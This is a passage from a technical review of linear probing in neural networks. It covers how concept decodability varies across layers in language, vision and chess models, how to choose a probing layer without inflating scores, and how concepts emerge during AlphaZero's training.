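Later studies broadly supported this order but showed that it was less tidy. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) found a similar sequence in a Dutch BERT and a multilingual one, but the best layers were consistently earlier in the multilingual model. Its closer analysis of part-of-speech tagging also cast doubt on a neatly ordered pipeline. Raw accuracy can also mislead about order. The ranking of ELMo's two layers reversed once Hewitt and Liang accounted for memorised words. Some probes of BERT still peak in its late-middle layers. In *Construction Identification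 and Disambiguation Using BERT* (2025), probes for phrases of the form "day to day" were best at rejecting scrambled versions at layer 9.

In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) extended the comparison to 25 models, from BERT and GPT-2 to Llama 3.1. They probed for a word's dictionary form ("walk" for "walked") and for its inflection, such as past tense or plural. Linear probes for inflection were mostly 90% to 100% accurate at every layer. For the dictionary form, accuracy started between 80% and 100% and declined with depth, and neither concept peaked in the middle layers.

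In English, linear probe accuracy fell most steeply in DeBERTa-v3, from 90% to 30%. This model is trained to detect words that another network has swapped in, so its last layer only has to produce a yes-or-no answer for each word. That may be why so little of the word's identity is still easy to read there. Probes with a hidden layer lost less accuracy than linear ones, so some of the information was still present in a non-linear form. But Li and Subramani used the same L2 penalty at every layer, and if activations grew with depth, the regularisation would have been weaker in later layers, which could account for part of the linear decline.

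### Do harder concepts need deeper layers?

In *Exploring Concept Depth*, Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024) proposed the more general rule that models acquire more complex concepts at deeper layers. They fitted L2-regularized logistic regression at each layer of nine models from the Gemma, LLaMA 2 and Qwen families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Their nine datasets covered facts, emotion and reasoning. To measure difficulty, they recorded how often Llama 3 8B answered the same questions correctly when asked directly.

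They define the "converging point" as the deepest layer whose accuracy is within 3% of the previous layer's. On a flat curve, this is simply the last layer, so the probe scores themselves are a better guide. These are the AUROCs for LLaMA 2 7B, from the dataset on which Llama 3 did worst to the one on which it did best:

| Dataset | Llama 3 correct | First layer | 25% depth | 50% depth | 67% depth | Last layer |
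|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coinflip: is the coin still heads up? | 51% | 0.525 | 0.612 | **0.977** | 0.966 | 0.900 |
| Counterfact: true or false facts | 53% | 0.491 | 0.754 | **0.894** | 0.872 | 0.818 |
| CommonClaim: common knowledge | 56% | 0.617 | 0.699 | **0.738** | 0.729 | 0.731 |
| Sarcasm: news headlines | 66% | 0.773 | 0.961 | **0.976** | 0.973 | 0.955 |
| StrategyQA: multi-step questions | 70% | 0.608 | 0.712 | **0.827** | 0.805 | 0.744 |
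| HateEval: hate speech | 76% | 0.814 | 0.887 | 0.883 | 0.880 | **0.914** |
| Cities: which country a city is in | 77% | 0.472 | 0.978 | **1.000** | **1.000** | **1.000** |
| STSA: film-review sentences | 90% | 0.744 | 0.913 | 0.954 | 0.957 | **0.984** |
| IMDb: film reviews | 94% | 0.799 | 0.972 | 0.984 | 0.985 | **0.987** |

The five hardest datasets all peak halfway through the network. Three of the four easiest peak at the last layer, though IMDb is almost flat from the middle onward. If anything, harder datasets peak earlier, which is the reverse of the rule. The results for Gemma 7B are broadly similar, with Coinflip, Counterfact and StrategyQA peaking at 50% or 67% depth, and HateEval and IMDb at the last layer.

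The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that some concepts become decodable later than others. At 25% depth, the IMDb probe had almost reached its best score, while the Coinflip probe was not far above chance. But difficulty does not explain these differences well either. Llama 3 did worse on Sarcasm than on StrategyQA, yet sarcasm was almost fully decodable at 25% depth and the StrategyQA answers were not.

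How early a probe succeeds may depend more on whether individual words reveal the label. Reviews and hateful comments contain words that indicate the label, and probes at the first layer reached 0.74 to 0.81 on those datasets. In Coinflip, the answer depends on whether the number of flips is odd or even, which no single word reveals, so the network has to combine several parts of the prompt before a linear probe can succeed.

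The declines in late layers may have a separate cause. Each prompt asks for the label itself, such as "True" or "False". If the probe uses the last token, as is usual, it reads the activation from which the model produces its answer. When the model answers well, its next token usually matches the label, so the label should stay decodable up to the last layer, as an image classifier's own classes do. The correct label may be harder to decode in the last layers when the model often answers wrongly. This is only a hypothesis, because the accuracies in the table come from Llama 3 rather than the probed model. Comparing each model's answers with its own probe scores would test it directly.

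Several features of the datasets also affect how deep a concept appears to be. Jin and colleagues describe CommonClaim as understood in shallow layers because accuracy is already 74% at the first layer. But the F1 score there, which measures how well the probe finds the rarer class, is 0.03, so the probe almost always predicts the more common class. The AUROC keeps rising until the middle of the network. On STSA, accuracy is misleadingly low. It is only 51% at 25% depth, although the AUROC is 0.913, because the probe ranks the reviews well but puts its cut-off in the wrong place.

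Wrong labels can also make a concept appear decodable only at later layers than it really is. Jin and colleagues treat 70% accuracy as the threshold for effective comprehension. If 20% of the labels are wrong at random, a probe must predict the true answer 83% of the time to score 70%. With clean labels, probes might have crossed the threshold several layers earlier.

The prompts also differ in wording. The sarcasm prompt defines sarcasm and tells the model to think carefully, while the StrategyQA prompt opens with a worked example about Queen Elizabeth. The classification of concepts as easy or complex is partly circular because it is based in part on the depth at which the probes succeeded. CommonClaim counts as easy and StrategyQA as complex, although Llama 3 scored 56% on the first and 70% on the second.

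### How the choice of token changes the curve

Consider a dataset of sentence pairs such as "The bank lost some money." and "The bank lost some soil." The concept is whether "bank" means a company or the side of a river. Where a probe can succeed depends on both the token and the layer:

| Token read | Token embeddings | Later layers, causal model | Later layers, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| "bank" | Chance | Chance | Can be decodable |
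| "money" or "soil" | Decodable | Decodable | Decodable |
| Full stop | Chance | Can be decodable | Can be decodable |
| Mean of all tokens | Decodable | Decodable | Decodable |

Suppose a probe must distinguish two senses of "bank" in sentences that both begin "The bank", one ending in "money" and the other in "soil". In a causal model, the activation at "bank" depends only on "The bank", so a probe there stays at chance at every layer. The full stop has the same embedding in both sentences, but attention can bring in information from "money" or "soil" at later layers. At the last word, or in the mean over tokens, the concept is already decodable from the embeddings because the words differ. Probe accuracy for one concept in one model can therefore stay at chance, rise with depth or start high, depending on which activations are probed.

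Researchers who probe causal models often read the last token of the relevant phrase because it has access to the whole phrase. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026) probed for analogies this way at every layer of Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. If a concept belongs to a single word, the same reasoning favours the last token of that word, or a later token if the evidence for the concept comes after the word.

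Whether averaging over tokens helps depends on how many of them carry the concept. Suppose a text has 100 tokens with independent noise of equal size. If every token carries the same signal, averaging keeps the signal and divides the noise by ten. If only one token carries it, averaging divides the signal by 100 and the noise by ten, so the signal-to-noise ratio is a tenth of what it would be at that token. Averaging is therefore better for detecting the tone of a review than a single misspelt name. If attention spreads a concept from one token to many, the concept may also seem to emerge in a later layer when the probe reads the mean.

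The first token causes a further problem for averages. In the earlier example, its activation was 1,000 times as long as the others, and it hardly varies with the input. Its contribution to the mean is therefore 20 times as long as another token's activation in a 50-token text, but only 10 times as long in a 100-token text. This makes the mean depend on the length of the text, which a probe can use if, for example, toxic comments tend to be short. Odonnat and colleagues avoid this by averaging only over content tokens, which excludes special tokens such as the one that marks the beginning of a text.

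### Does the pattern hold in newer and larger models?

In layer sweeps from 2026, probes still tend to work best in the middle and late-middle layers. In a November study of language models, Odonnat and colleagues found that probing the second normalisation step 60% of the way through the model worked better than probing the last layer's residual stream in most evaluations, although probing a different module may explain part of the difference.

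The best layer is often barely better than the layers around it. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) measured AUROC at different depths in a LLaMA, a Qwen and a Gemma model. On 4,000 questions from the PopQA dataset, every layer tested from three-eighths of the depth upward scored within 0.01 of the best layer in LLaMA and Qwen, and within 0.03 in Gemma. On truthfulness, sentiment and PopQA, the layer the researchers had chosen scored at most 0.006 below the best.

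When probe performance varies little across layers, changing the dataset can move the peak far. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports peaks between 40% and 90% of depth for probes with a hidden layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the peak was at layer 14, 15 or 17 on three natural-language datasets but at layer 28 on a synthetic one. Several late layers had perfect scores on the synthetic data, so the choice of layer 28 among them was arbitrary.

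How decodability changes with depth also depends on the measure, even for the same activations. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) scored individual dimensions, without fitting a probe, for 175 concepts in four models with 32 to 64 layers. The average score hardly changed with depth, but the number of concepts that the method could discover without labels followed a U-shaped curve, with its lowest point 22% to 33% of the way through the layers.

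Larger models seem to make concepts decodable at an earlier relative depth, but the evidence is uneven. At 25% depth, the AUROC for Counterfact was 0.754 in LLaMA 2 7B and 0.859 in LLaMA 2 13B. However, that depth is layer 8 in the smaller model and layer 10 in the larger one, so the larger model had two more layers in which to compute the answer. On Coinflip, which had only 500 examples, the score at half depth was lower in the larger model (0.886) than in the smaller one (0.977).

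Li and Subramani found that the layer patterns for dictionary form and inflection stayed much the same after instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests. But tuning can change how decodable a concept is. In *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026), which tested syntax, the best probe score fell from 0.812 to 0.625 after tuning in Llama-3.2-1B and by 11% in Qwen3-0.6B. In Gemma-4 E4B, the average score rose from 0.569 to 0.660, but scores for the same model varied by 0.05 to 0.06 between random seeds, so the increase is uncertain. The results of a layer sweep on a base model therefore may not hold for its instruction-tuned version.

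## How should the layer be chosen?

Results from other networks suggest where to look, but they seldom single out one layer for a new concept. Researchers make the final choice in four main ways. For a network with 32 layers, these involve:

| Procedure | What the researcher computes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | One probe, at a location that worked well elsewhere | The location may be poor for this concept |
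| Layer sweep | 32 probes, or 256 with eight modules per layer | The highest of many scores is partly luck |
| Another criterion | A few statistics for each layer | The criterion may not predict how well a probe works |
| Several layers together | One larger probe | The score no longer belongs to any one layer |

### A fixed rule

In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat and colleagues tested fixed rules with more than 144,000 linear probing evaluations. Nearly 90,000 of them covered 15 vision transformers on 18 image-classification datasets. The rest covered nine language models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families on 24 text-classification tasks. Each probe read one of eight outputs in a layer, averaged over the image patches or text tokens. A layer computes them in this order:

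| Output | What the vector contains |
|---|---|
| First normalisation | The incoming residual stream, rescaled for each token |
| Attention | What attention adds to the stream |
| Residual stream after attention | The sum so far |
| Second normalisation | That sum, rescaled for each token |
| First feedforward map | A linear function of the rescaled sum, usually with more dimensions |
| Non-linear step | The same numbers after a non-linear function |
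| Second feedforward map | What the feedforward network adds to the stream |
| Residual stream after the feedforward network | The layer's final output |

The outputs of the non-linear step are often called feedforward activations. Many newer models also multiply these outputs by a second linear map, and the study probes that product.

The study's baseline was the residual stream at the end of the last layer. For each layer ℓ and module m, the gain was

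g(ℓ, m) = accuracy(ℓ, m) − accuracy(last layer, residual stream)

Odonnat and colleagues then looked for one location that would capture most of the gain available from the best layer and module. For vision models they settled on the last layer's feedforward activations. For language models they settled on the second normalisation 60% of the way through, which in a 32-layer model is layer 18, counting from zero. These are the average shares of the best possible gain:

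| Location | Vision | Language |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, best layer | 31.9% | 39.3% |
| Fixed rule | 41.9% | 86.0% |
| The rule's module, best layer | 78.1% | 99.8% |

In both cases, a single probe in the right module usually did better than a search through every layer of the residual stream. The language rule raised accuracy by an average of 2.44 percentage points and beat the baseline in 77.8% of 216 model-task combinations. The vision rule beat the baseline in 63.7% of 270 combinations. Among models with 307 million parameters, its average gain ranged from 0.4 points for DINOv3 to 2.3 points for a supervised transformer.

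The 42% and 86% are not directly comparable because the study picked the best location for each combination of model and dataset in vision, but only one location per model in language, using average accuracy over all 24 tasks. Picking a location for each language task would have raised the best possible gain, so the language rule would have captured a smaller share of it.

For language models, the choice of module mattered more than the choice of depth. Moving the residual-stream probe from the last layer to 60% depth gained about 0.5 points on average, but lost 1.1 points in the smallest Llama model. Probing the output of the second normalisation at that depth gained about two points more. Since this output is a rescaled copy of the residual stream after attention, the improvement probably comes from the scaling rather than from extra information. Normalisation gives every token's activation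 a similar length before averaging, so a few very long ones cannot dominate the mean. Researchers who have saved the residual stream for each token can test this explanation by dividing each activation by its root-mean-square value before averaging.

For vision models, the feedforward activations were the best module in 64.8% of combinations, while the next most successful module was best in 9.3%. Their extra dimensions may explain part of this. But the first feedforward map has just as many dimensions and was best in at most 9.3% of combinations, so the non-linear function must matter too. A linear probe on that function's output is equivalent to a probe with one hidden layer on the second normalisation, whose hidden weights were fixed when the network was trained. A high score on these activations is a good reason to use them as features, but it does not show that the concept is linearly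 decodable from the residual stream.

A fixed rule takes almost no effort and avoids a search on the researcher's own data. However, Odonnat and colleagues acknowledge that they chose both rules after seeing the test scores, so the rules could perform worse on new models and tasks. The 60% figure is a compromise, since the best depth was around 70% for Qwen3 and near 50% for Llama 3 and Gemma 3. They tested only averaged activations on classification tasks, so their results provide little guidance for a probe that reads the last token or for a concept that belongs to a single word.

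### Why the vision rule uses the last layer

The vision rule is for choosing a single location to use across all models and datasets. The best location was in the last layer more often than in any other. For many datasets it was earlier, usually in the second half of the network, but the exact depth varied. The rule is therefore compatible with the evidence that many concepts are easiest to decode before the end of an image network, because later layers discard details that the training task doesn't need.

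The cost of using one depth varies greatly between datasets. These are average gains over the baseline, in percentage points, for the four models with 307 million parameters:

| Dataset | Last-layer feedforward activations | Best layer and module |
|---|---|---|
| Food-101, photographs of dishes | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| Quickdraw, quick doodles | 2.2 | 6.6 |
| RxRx1, microscope images of cells | 0.7 | 4.4 |

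The fixed rule captures most of the available gain on photographs of food, but a third or less on doodles and cells, which look much less like typical training photographs. The researchers fitted the CIFAR-10 probes to clean images and tested them on corrupted ones, so the shift towards earlier layers on heavily corrupted images may have happened partly because probes on those layers transferred better.

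The evidence supports using the last layer by default for familiar images and searching across layers for unfamiliar ones. The search can be limited to feedforward activations. In a 24-layer network, this takes 24 probes instead of the 192 needed to cover every module in every layer, and it captured 78.1% of the best possible gain.

### Running a layer sweep

For a layer sweep, the researcher runs the network over the labelled examples once, saves the activations at every layer, and fits a probe to each layer, tuning the penalty separately for each. With 2,000 comments, 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per comment at each layer, the saved activations take up about half a gigabyte at two bytes per number. Trying ten penalty strengths at each layer means 320 fits.

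The number of candidates grows quickly when researchers also divide up the layers. They commonly probe each attention head (one of several parallel units within an attention module) separately. *Activations as Features* (2025) counts 1,024 probes for Llama-2-7b-chat, which has 32 layers of 32 heads.

A researcher can save work by probing every fourth layer first, then probing the layers around the best one. This usually works because each layer changes the residual stream only a little. It can fail when the probe's score has two separate peaks, or when it jumps between neighbouring layers, as it did between layers 8 and 9 of the tabular model TabPFNv2.

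### Why the best score is inflated

Suppose a concept is equally decodable at all 32 layers, with a true accuracy of 80%, and the researcher scores every probe on 500 test examples. The standard error of each score is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) ≈ 0.018

or 1.8 percentage points. Some layers will score above 80% by chance and others below. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the highest of 32 scores is on average 2.07 standard errors above the true value. The best layer will therefore appear to be about 83.7% accurate, which is 3.7 points too high. It will also appear to be the best layer, although no layer is better than any other. With 1,024 attention heads instead of 32 layers, the same calculation gives an inflation of about 5.8 points.

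In practice the errors are correlated, because every probe is tested on the same 500 examples. An unusually hard test set lowers all the scores together, which doesn't affect their ranking. If the errors of every pair of layers have a correlation of r, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − r). With a correlation of 0.8, it falls from 3.7 points to about 1.7. This formula is only a rough guide, because errors are usually more correlated between neighbouring layers than between distant ones.

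Inflation also depends on how much the layers differ in true accuracy. If one layer is 90% accurate and the others are 80% accurate, that layer will be chosen almost every time and its score will hardly be inflated. Inflation is worst when accuracy is nearly the same across layers, which is common in language models.

The best possible gains in the study by Odonnat and colleagues are inflated in the same way. The study calls them "oracle" gains because finding them requires the test scores. In a 24-layer network with eight modules per layer, each gain comes from the highest of 192 scores, so the percentages probably understate the share of the real gain that the fixed rules capture. But choosing the rules from those same test scores makes the rules look better than they are.

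### Choosing on validation data

The remedy is to use different examples for choosing the layer and for reporting its score:

1. Fit the probes at every layer on the training examples.
2. Choose the penalty and the layer on the validation examples.
3. Score the chosen probe once on test examples that played no part in the first two steps.

In the earlier example, the chosen layer's validation score would still be too high, but its test score would average 80%. With 500 test examples, the 95% confidence interval would be about 3.5 points on either side. If the researcher looks at all 32 test scores and then switches to a layer that scores higher, the reported test score will be inflated too.

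If there are too few examples for three sets, the researcher can use nested cross-validation instead. They divide the examples into, say, five parts and hold out each part in turn. Each time, they choose the layer and penalty by cross-validation within the other four parts, then score the resulting probe on the held-out part. The chosen layer may differ across the five runs, so the average score describes the whole procedure, including the choice of layer. The spread of chosen layers shows how uncertain that choice is.

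A baseline's layer should be chosen in the same way as the trained network's. If the researcher picks the best of 32 layers in the trained network, they should also pick the best of 32 layers in the untrained network, using the same validation examples. Otherwise the trained network has 32 chances to score well and the baseline has only one.

### Reporting a range of layers

Even a correct test score does not show that the chosen layer is better than its neighbours. To show that, a researcher needs a confidence interval for the difference between two layers' scores on the same examples.

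Suppose the probe at layer 16 labels 408 of 500 examples correctly and the probe at layer 12 labels 400 correctly. Only the examples on which one is right and the other wrong can separate them. Let b be the 28 examples that only layer 16 gets right and c the 20 that only layer 12 gets right. With n examples in total, the difference is (b − c)/n, or 1.6 points, and its standard error is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n ≈ 0.014

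The 95% interval for the difference between the two layers' scores runs from −1.1 to 4.3 points, so the layers are effectively tied. Treating the scores as coming from separate test sets would have raised the standard error from 1.4 to 2.5 points, which could hide a real difference.

Comparing the top-scoring layer with each of the others in this way gives a range of layers whose scores cannot be distinguished from its own. The range is approximate because the top score is partly luck, so 95% intervals will sometimes exclude a layer that is just as good.

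The bootstrap is a simpler way to measure how much the choice of layer depends on chance in the validation set. Using predictions already saved, the researcher resamples the validation examples with replacement a thousand times and records which layer scores highest each time. If layer 17 scores highest a quarter of the time and one of layers 14 to 20 does so 95% of the time, the report should give layers 14 to 20 as the likely location. Examples from the same person, animal or document should be resampled together. Measuring chance in the training set as well requires refitting the probes.

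The choice within the range can depend on practical needs. A detector that must act quickly can use the earliest layer in the range. A researcher who plans to repeat the experiment on other datasets might prefer a layer near the middle.

Another option is to summarise the whole curve. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) reports the layer with the highest accuracy alongside a centre of mass,

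Σ ℓ·a(ℓ) / Σ a(ℓ)

where a(ℓ) is the test accuracy at layer ℓ. Dividing by the index of the last layer puts the result on a scale from 0 to 1. It is much more stable than the peak, since no single lucky score can move it far, but it also responds weakly to real differences. If accuracy on a yes-or-no concept rises steadily from 50% at the first layer to 90% at the last, the centre of mass is only 0.55, barely past the middle. Subtracting the 50% expected from guessing before taking the average moves it to about two-thirds.

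### Informative and regular layers

In *Concept Probing*, Ribeiro, Leote and Leite (2025) propose an automatic method that selects a layer by how informative and regular its activations are with respect to the concept, rather than by the probe's accuracy. They report testing it on several neural networks and datasets.

The two properties are worth combining. A companion paper, *On the Performance of Concept Probing* (2025), treats a probe as an estimator of the mutual information between activations and a concept, so that higher accuracy means more information.

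But in the earlier example, where the concept is present when two numbers a and b are equal, the pair and the product ab are equally informative about the concept, though a linear probe can predict it only from the product. A criterion based on information alone would score a layer containing the pair and a layer containing the product equally. A criterion that also counts regular arrangement could score the layer with the product higher.

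A linear probe predicts well only if the layer contains the information in a form the probe can use, so validation loss already reflects both properties. A separate criterion for choosing the layer is more useful if it takes less compute than fitting the probes, or if the researcher plans to use a slower, non-linear probe. It still needs labelled examples. To justify replacing a sweep over layers, it should use less compute and pick layers that match the test scores of those chosen by validation accuracy.

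### Waiting for the direction to settle

A second approach looks at how the concept's direction changes from layer to layer. Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, argues that picking the single best layer takes a snapshot of a process that extends over many layers. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, turns this idea into a method for choosing where to probe:

1. Collect about 250 pairs of sentences for a concept, where one sentence expresses it and a matched one does not. Record the residual stream at the last token of each sentence, at every layer.
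2. At each layer, calculate the difference between the two class means and scale it to length 1. This is the concept's direction, u.
3. Measure how well the classes separate at each layer.
4. Find the peaks of the separation curve, and divide the network into segments at the low points between them. Each segment is a "concept allocation zone".
5. Take the direction at the last layer of a segment as the probe, and use it at the following layer, called the handoff layer.

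The separation in step 3 is

S(ℓ) = ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖ / √(½(tr Σ₁ + tr Σ₀))

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the class means at layer ℓ and tr Σ is the total variance within a class. The deepest segment always ends at the network's last layer, which then also serves as the handoff layer. The method needs no optimisation, so it costs less than a sweep with logistic regression.

The motivation is that a concept's direction rotates within a segment and then settles. Across 29 language models and 17 concepts, Henry found that the directions at the start and end of a segment had an average cosine similarity of 0.285, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. In seven of the models, directions estimated at the same layer from two halves of the data had a similarity of about 0.97. Directions at the start of a segment are harder to estimate, so part of the gap is noise, but the gap is so large that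 most of it is probably a real change in direction.

This rotation matters if a researcher fits a probe at one layer and uses it at another. It matters much less in an ordinary sweep, where each layer's probe is fitted to the direction at that layer.

The method also does not check that the direction has settled. The first version of the paper, from May 2026, described a rotation threshold, but the August revision explains that the code never used one and that the handoff layer depends only on the separation curve.

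Henry's main test removed the concept's direction from the activations and measured how much separation between the classes remained at the last layer. For an activation h and a direction u of length 1, the edited activation is

h − (h·u)u

In 341 of 493 combinations of model and concept (69.2%), removing the direction at the handoff layer reduced the final separation more than removing it at the peak. But depth alone could explain this result, because the handoff layer is never earlier than the peak, and a later edit leaves the network fewer layers in which to rebuild the concept.

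Henry tested whether handoff layers are better places to intervene than other layers at a similar depth. When the direction was removed at equal numbers of handoff and control layers, the handoff layers won in 263 of 493 cases (53.3%), which is indistinguishable from chance. An earlier version of the test gave them a win rate of 94.5%, but it removed the direction at every handoff layer of a concept, 2.57 on average, and at only one control layer. Henry withdrew the claim that handoff layers are better places to intervene. The corrected test is still imperfect, because in 453 cases at least one control layer came from inside a segment. In the other 40 cases, the handoff layers won only 16 times.

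The handoff layers fared better against randomly placed layers, outperforming them in 169 of 221 cases. In three of the 13 models tested, however, they did not outperform them on most concepts. The random layers were not matched to the handoff layers for depth, so this comparison cannot show that settling was responsible.

The most relevant test for choosing a layer is how well its probes classify new examples. Henry compared the handoff layer and the peak this way on six models and 17 concepts. With difference-of-means probes, their average AUROCs differed by only 0.0055, and the confidence interval for the difference included zero. The fitting method mattered much more than the choice between these two layers. Switching from difference of means to logistic regression at the same layer raised the average AUROC from 0.965 to 0.998.

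The selected layer can also be unstable. Henry split the sentence pairs in half and ran the method on each half. In the seven comparison models, the two halves gave the same handoff layer for only 6 to 14 of 17 concepts. In Gemma-2-2B, they agreed for 3 of 16 concepts, but that model's directions were themselves poorly estimated, with a similarity of 0.76 between halves. Checking agreement between halves takes little compute and is worth doing for any difference-of-means probe.

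In its August revision, Henry's *Enter The Concept Allocation Zone (CAZ)* found no significant difference in success rates between models with standard multi-head attention and models whose heads share some of their calculations. The original May 2026 post had reported rates of 78.3% and 47.1%, respectively. The revision added six models and remeasured some of the earlier results.

The separation curves are more useful. Henry found that they often had several peaks, with an average of 2.21 segments in the larger set of 493 combinations. Reporting only the layer with the highest separation would hide this. But the method counts segments without a significance test, so some of the smaller peaks may be noise. Bootstrapping the whole curve would show which peaks recur across resamples.

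### Where the score rises fastest

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* uses a related criterion to find where a network forms a concept. The layer with the highest probe accuracy may add nothing to the concept, because the residual stream carries earlier results forward. The paper selects what it calls the belief layer, where the average probe score of positive examples rises most steeply, provided that accuracy there is close to its peak.

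This is a reasonable way to narrow down where to look for the computation, but a sudden rise in the score may come from the fitting rather than from the network. Each layer has its own probe, and a probe with a weaker penalty gives more extreme scores even if the concept is no easier to decode. Comparing held-out losses under separately tuned penalties would reduce this problem. The paper describes the direction at the selected layer as causally grounded, but a steep rise in a probe's score is only correlational evidence. Other researchers use causal tests to choose the layer. Nolting and colleagues, for example, used layer 9 because adding the concept's direction there gave the best balance between a strong effect and little damage to the network's performance.

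### Reading several layers at once

If the aim is only to predict a label, the researcher doesn't have to choose one layer. Ciernik, Morik and colleagues (2026) developed a probe for vision transformers that uses every layer and learns how much weight to give each one. They described it in *Beyond the Final Layer* and later named the method Attentive Layer Fusion.

It takes two vectors from each layer: the average of the image patches, and the activation of a special token that summarises the whole image. A 12-layer network therefore supplies 24 vectors. The probe learns one query vector, q, and converts each of the 24 vectors into a key, kᵢ, and a value, vᵢ, using linear maps. It then computes

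αᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ/√m) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/√m)

fused vector = Σᵢ αᵢvᵢ

where m is the number of dimensions in each key. The weights α add up to 1. Several attention heads do this in parallel, and a linear map combines their results into one vector for a linear classifier. The network itself stays frozen.

Ciernik and colleagues tested the method on 20 datasets and nine networks: small, base and large versions of a supervised transformer, DINOv2 and CLIP, which learns to match images with text. The method's accuracy averaged 5.54 points higher than that of a linear probe on the last layer's summary token. The improvement was greatest for tasks that differed most from the network's original training.

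The 5.54-point gain combines the benefit of extra layers with any benefit from the fused probe's other differences: it also reads the patch averages and is much more flexible than a linear probe. For the base-size networks, adding more layers to the same type of probe increased the gain, so the extra layers did help. But the gain is measured against the last layer, so it doesn't show how much the fused probe would gain over a linear probe at the best single layer, chosen on validation data. That comparison would be more useful to a researcher deciding whether to run a sweep or combine layers.

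A simpler way to combine layers is to join all their vectors end to end and fit one linear probe. With 768 dimensions per vector, the 24 vectors give the probe 18,432 inputs. Ciernik and colleagues found this unstable with many layers. By Cover's count, a probe this wide can separate any labelling of up to 18,433 points in general position, so it needs strong regularisation on most datasets. Joining only two or three well-spaced layers makes the probe much smaller.

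Attentive Layer Fusion is nonlinear in the network's activations, because its weights α change with each image and multiply values that also depend on the image. With 768 dimensions, its maps contain about 4.7 million weights before the final classifier, whereas a linear probe on one vector needs only 768 weights and an offset per class. A high score therefore shows that a fairly flexible predictor can use the information somewhere in the network, but the concept may not be linearly decodable at any layer. A control task would help show how much the probe can memorise.

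The method also makes it harder to say where the network represents the concept, though the attention weights offer some evidence. *Revealing Task-Dependent Layer Relevance via Attentive Multi-Layer Fusion* (ICLR 2026 version) found that tasks similar to the original training relied on the last layer, while medical and satellite images benefited more from intermediate layers. This fits the results of single-layer sweeps.

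However, a large weight does not necessarily mean that a layer is especially important, because neighbouring layers share much of the same residual stream. If layers 8 and 9 supply identical value vectors, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give the same prediction as 0.5 and 0.5. A small weight can also have a large effect if it multiplies a long value vector.

Refitting the probe without some of the layers gives stronger evidence. If accuracy falls when layers 5 to 8 are missing, those layers supplied something the probe could not easily get elsewhere. If accuracy stays the same, they may still contain the information, because other layers can supply it too. Adding layers one at a time from the input, as Tenney, Das and Pavlick did with BERT, shows how many layers the probe needs for a good prediction. Both methods require many more fits, so a sweep of ordinary linear probes may be better for locating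 the information.

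## When during training do concepts become decodable?

A layer sweep on a finished network cannot show when a concept became decodable. The best-known study to probe every layer at many checkpoints used a chess network, and later studies have done the same with language models.

### Probing AlphaZero throughout its training

AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without using human games. Its neural network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's result. A search procedure uses both to look ahead. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) probed the network without the search, at checkpoints from a training run of one million steps.

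The network has 20 blocks. Each adds to the output of the previous one, much as transformer layers add to the residual stream. A block outputs 256 numbers for each of the board's 64 squares, or 16,384 in total.

A concept in this study was any quantity that a program could compute from a chess position. The researchers took 93 concepts from Stockfish 8, a conventional engine that combines scores for features such as material, threats and king safety into a total. They wrote another 116, such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen. Because programs computed the labels, the researchers could fit most probes to about 100,000 positions. For the numerical concepts, they used another 30,000 positions for validation and 30,000 for testing.

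All the positions came from human games and stayed the same at every checkpoint. If the researchers had used AlphaZero's own games, a probe's score might have changed just because the network was reaching different kinds of positions.

Each probe was a linear or logistic model with an L1 penalty. The researchers used the validation positions to choose the penalty's strength from three values for numerical concepts and two for yes-or-no concepts. They scored numerical concepts by R² and yes-or-no concepts by 2 × accuracy − 1, which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect probe.

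The study used two controls. A probe on the network's input showed whether a concept was already easy to read from the board. A second probe was trained to predict a random number assigned to each position, which serves the same purpose as shuffled labels.

For each concept, the researchers plotted the probe's score by block and training step. They call the result a what-when-where plot: what the network represents, when in training, and where in the network. These are some of the patterns they found:

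| Concept | Pattern |
|---|---|
| Each side's material, from piece counts | Decodable from the input and every block, at all stages of training |
| Stockfish's total score | Rises after step 16,000 and levels off by step 128,000 |
| Whether the opponent threatens checkmate in one move | Rises through all the blocks of the trained network |
| Stockfish's scores for threats and material imbalance | Peak at an early block of the trained network, then fall sharply |
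| Number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop | Low everywhere |

The decodability of many concepts began to rise around step 32,000, about 3% of the way through training. By step 64,000, the probe's R² for Stockfish's total score was above 0.75 after the tenth block. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) gives the bishop pair (having both bishops) as an example of a concept that took much longer. It was clearest very late in training, in the middle to late blocks.

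A second training run produced similar plots. AlphaZero's preferred moves varied more between runs. In a standard position from the Ruy Lopez opening, two of four runs ended with about 90% probability on one reply, and the other two with almost as much on a different one.

### Why some scores fall in later blocks

McGrath and colleagues offer two explanations for the fall in the scores for threats and imbalance. Later blocks may use these concepts in further calculations and then discard them, or may still encode them non-linearly. Either way, the concepts would be intermediate results that do not feed directly into the network's outputs. Fitting a probe with a hidden layer to the late blocks would help to decide between the explanations, because it could recover a concept that was still encoded non-linearly.

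A third explanation is that the information is still linear but spread over too many numbers for a probe made sparse by the L1 penalty. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical channel, one of the 256 sets of numbers that cover the board. This channel is positive on the square of the opponent's queen whenever a player can capture her, and zero everywhere else. A probe needs a weight on every square to detect all of these captures. With a strong L1 penalty, it keeps only the squares where the queen is most often in danger and misses captures elsewhere. Pawn concepts may have scored poorly for the same reason, since there are more pawns on the board than any other kind of piece.

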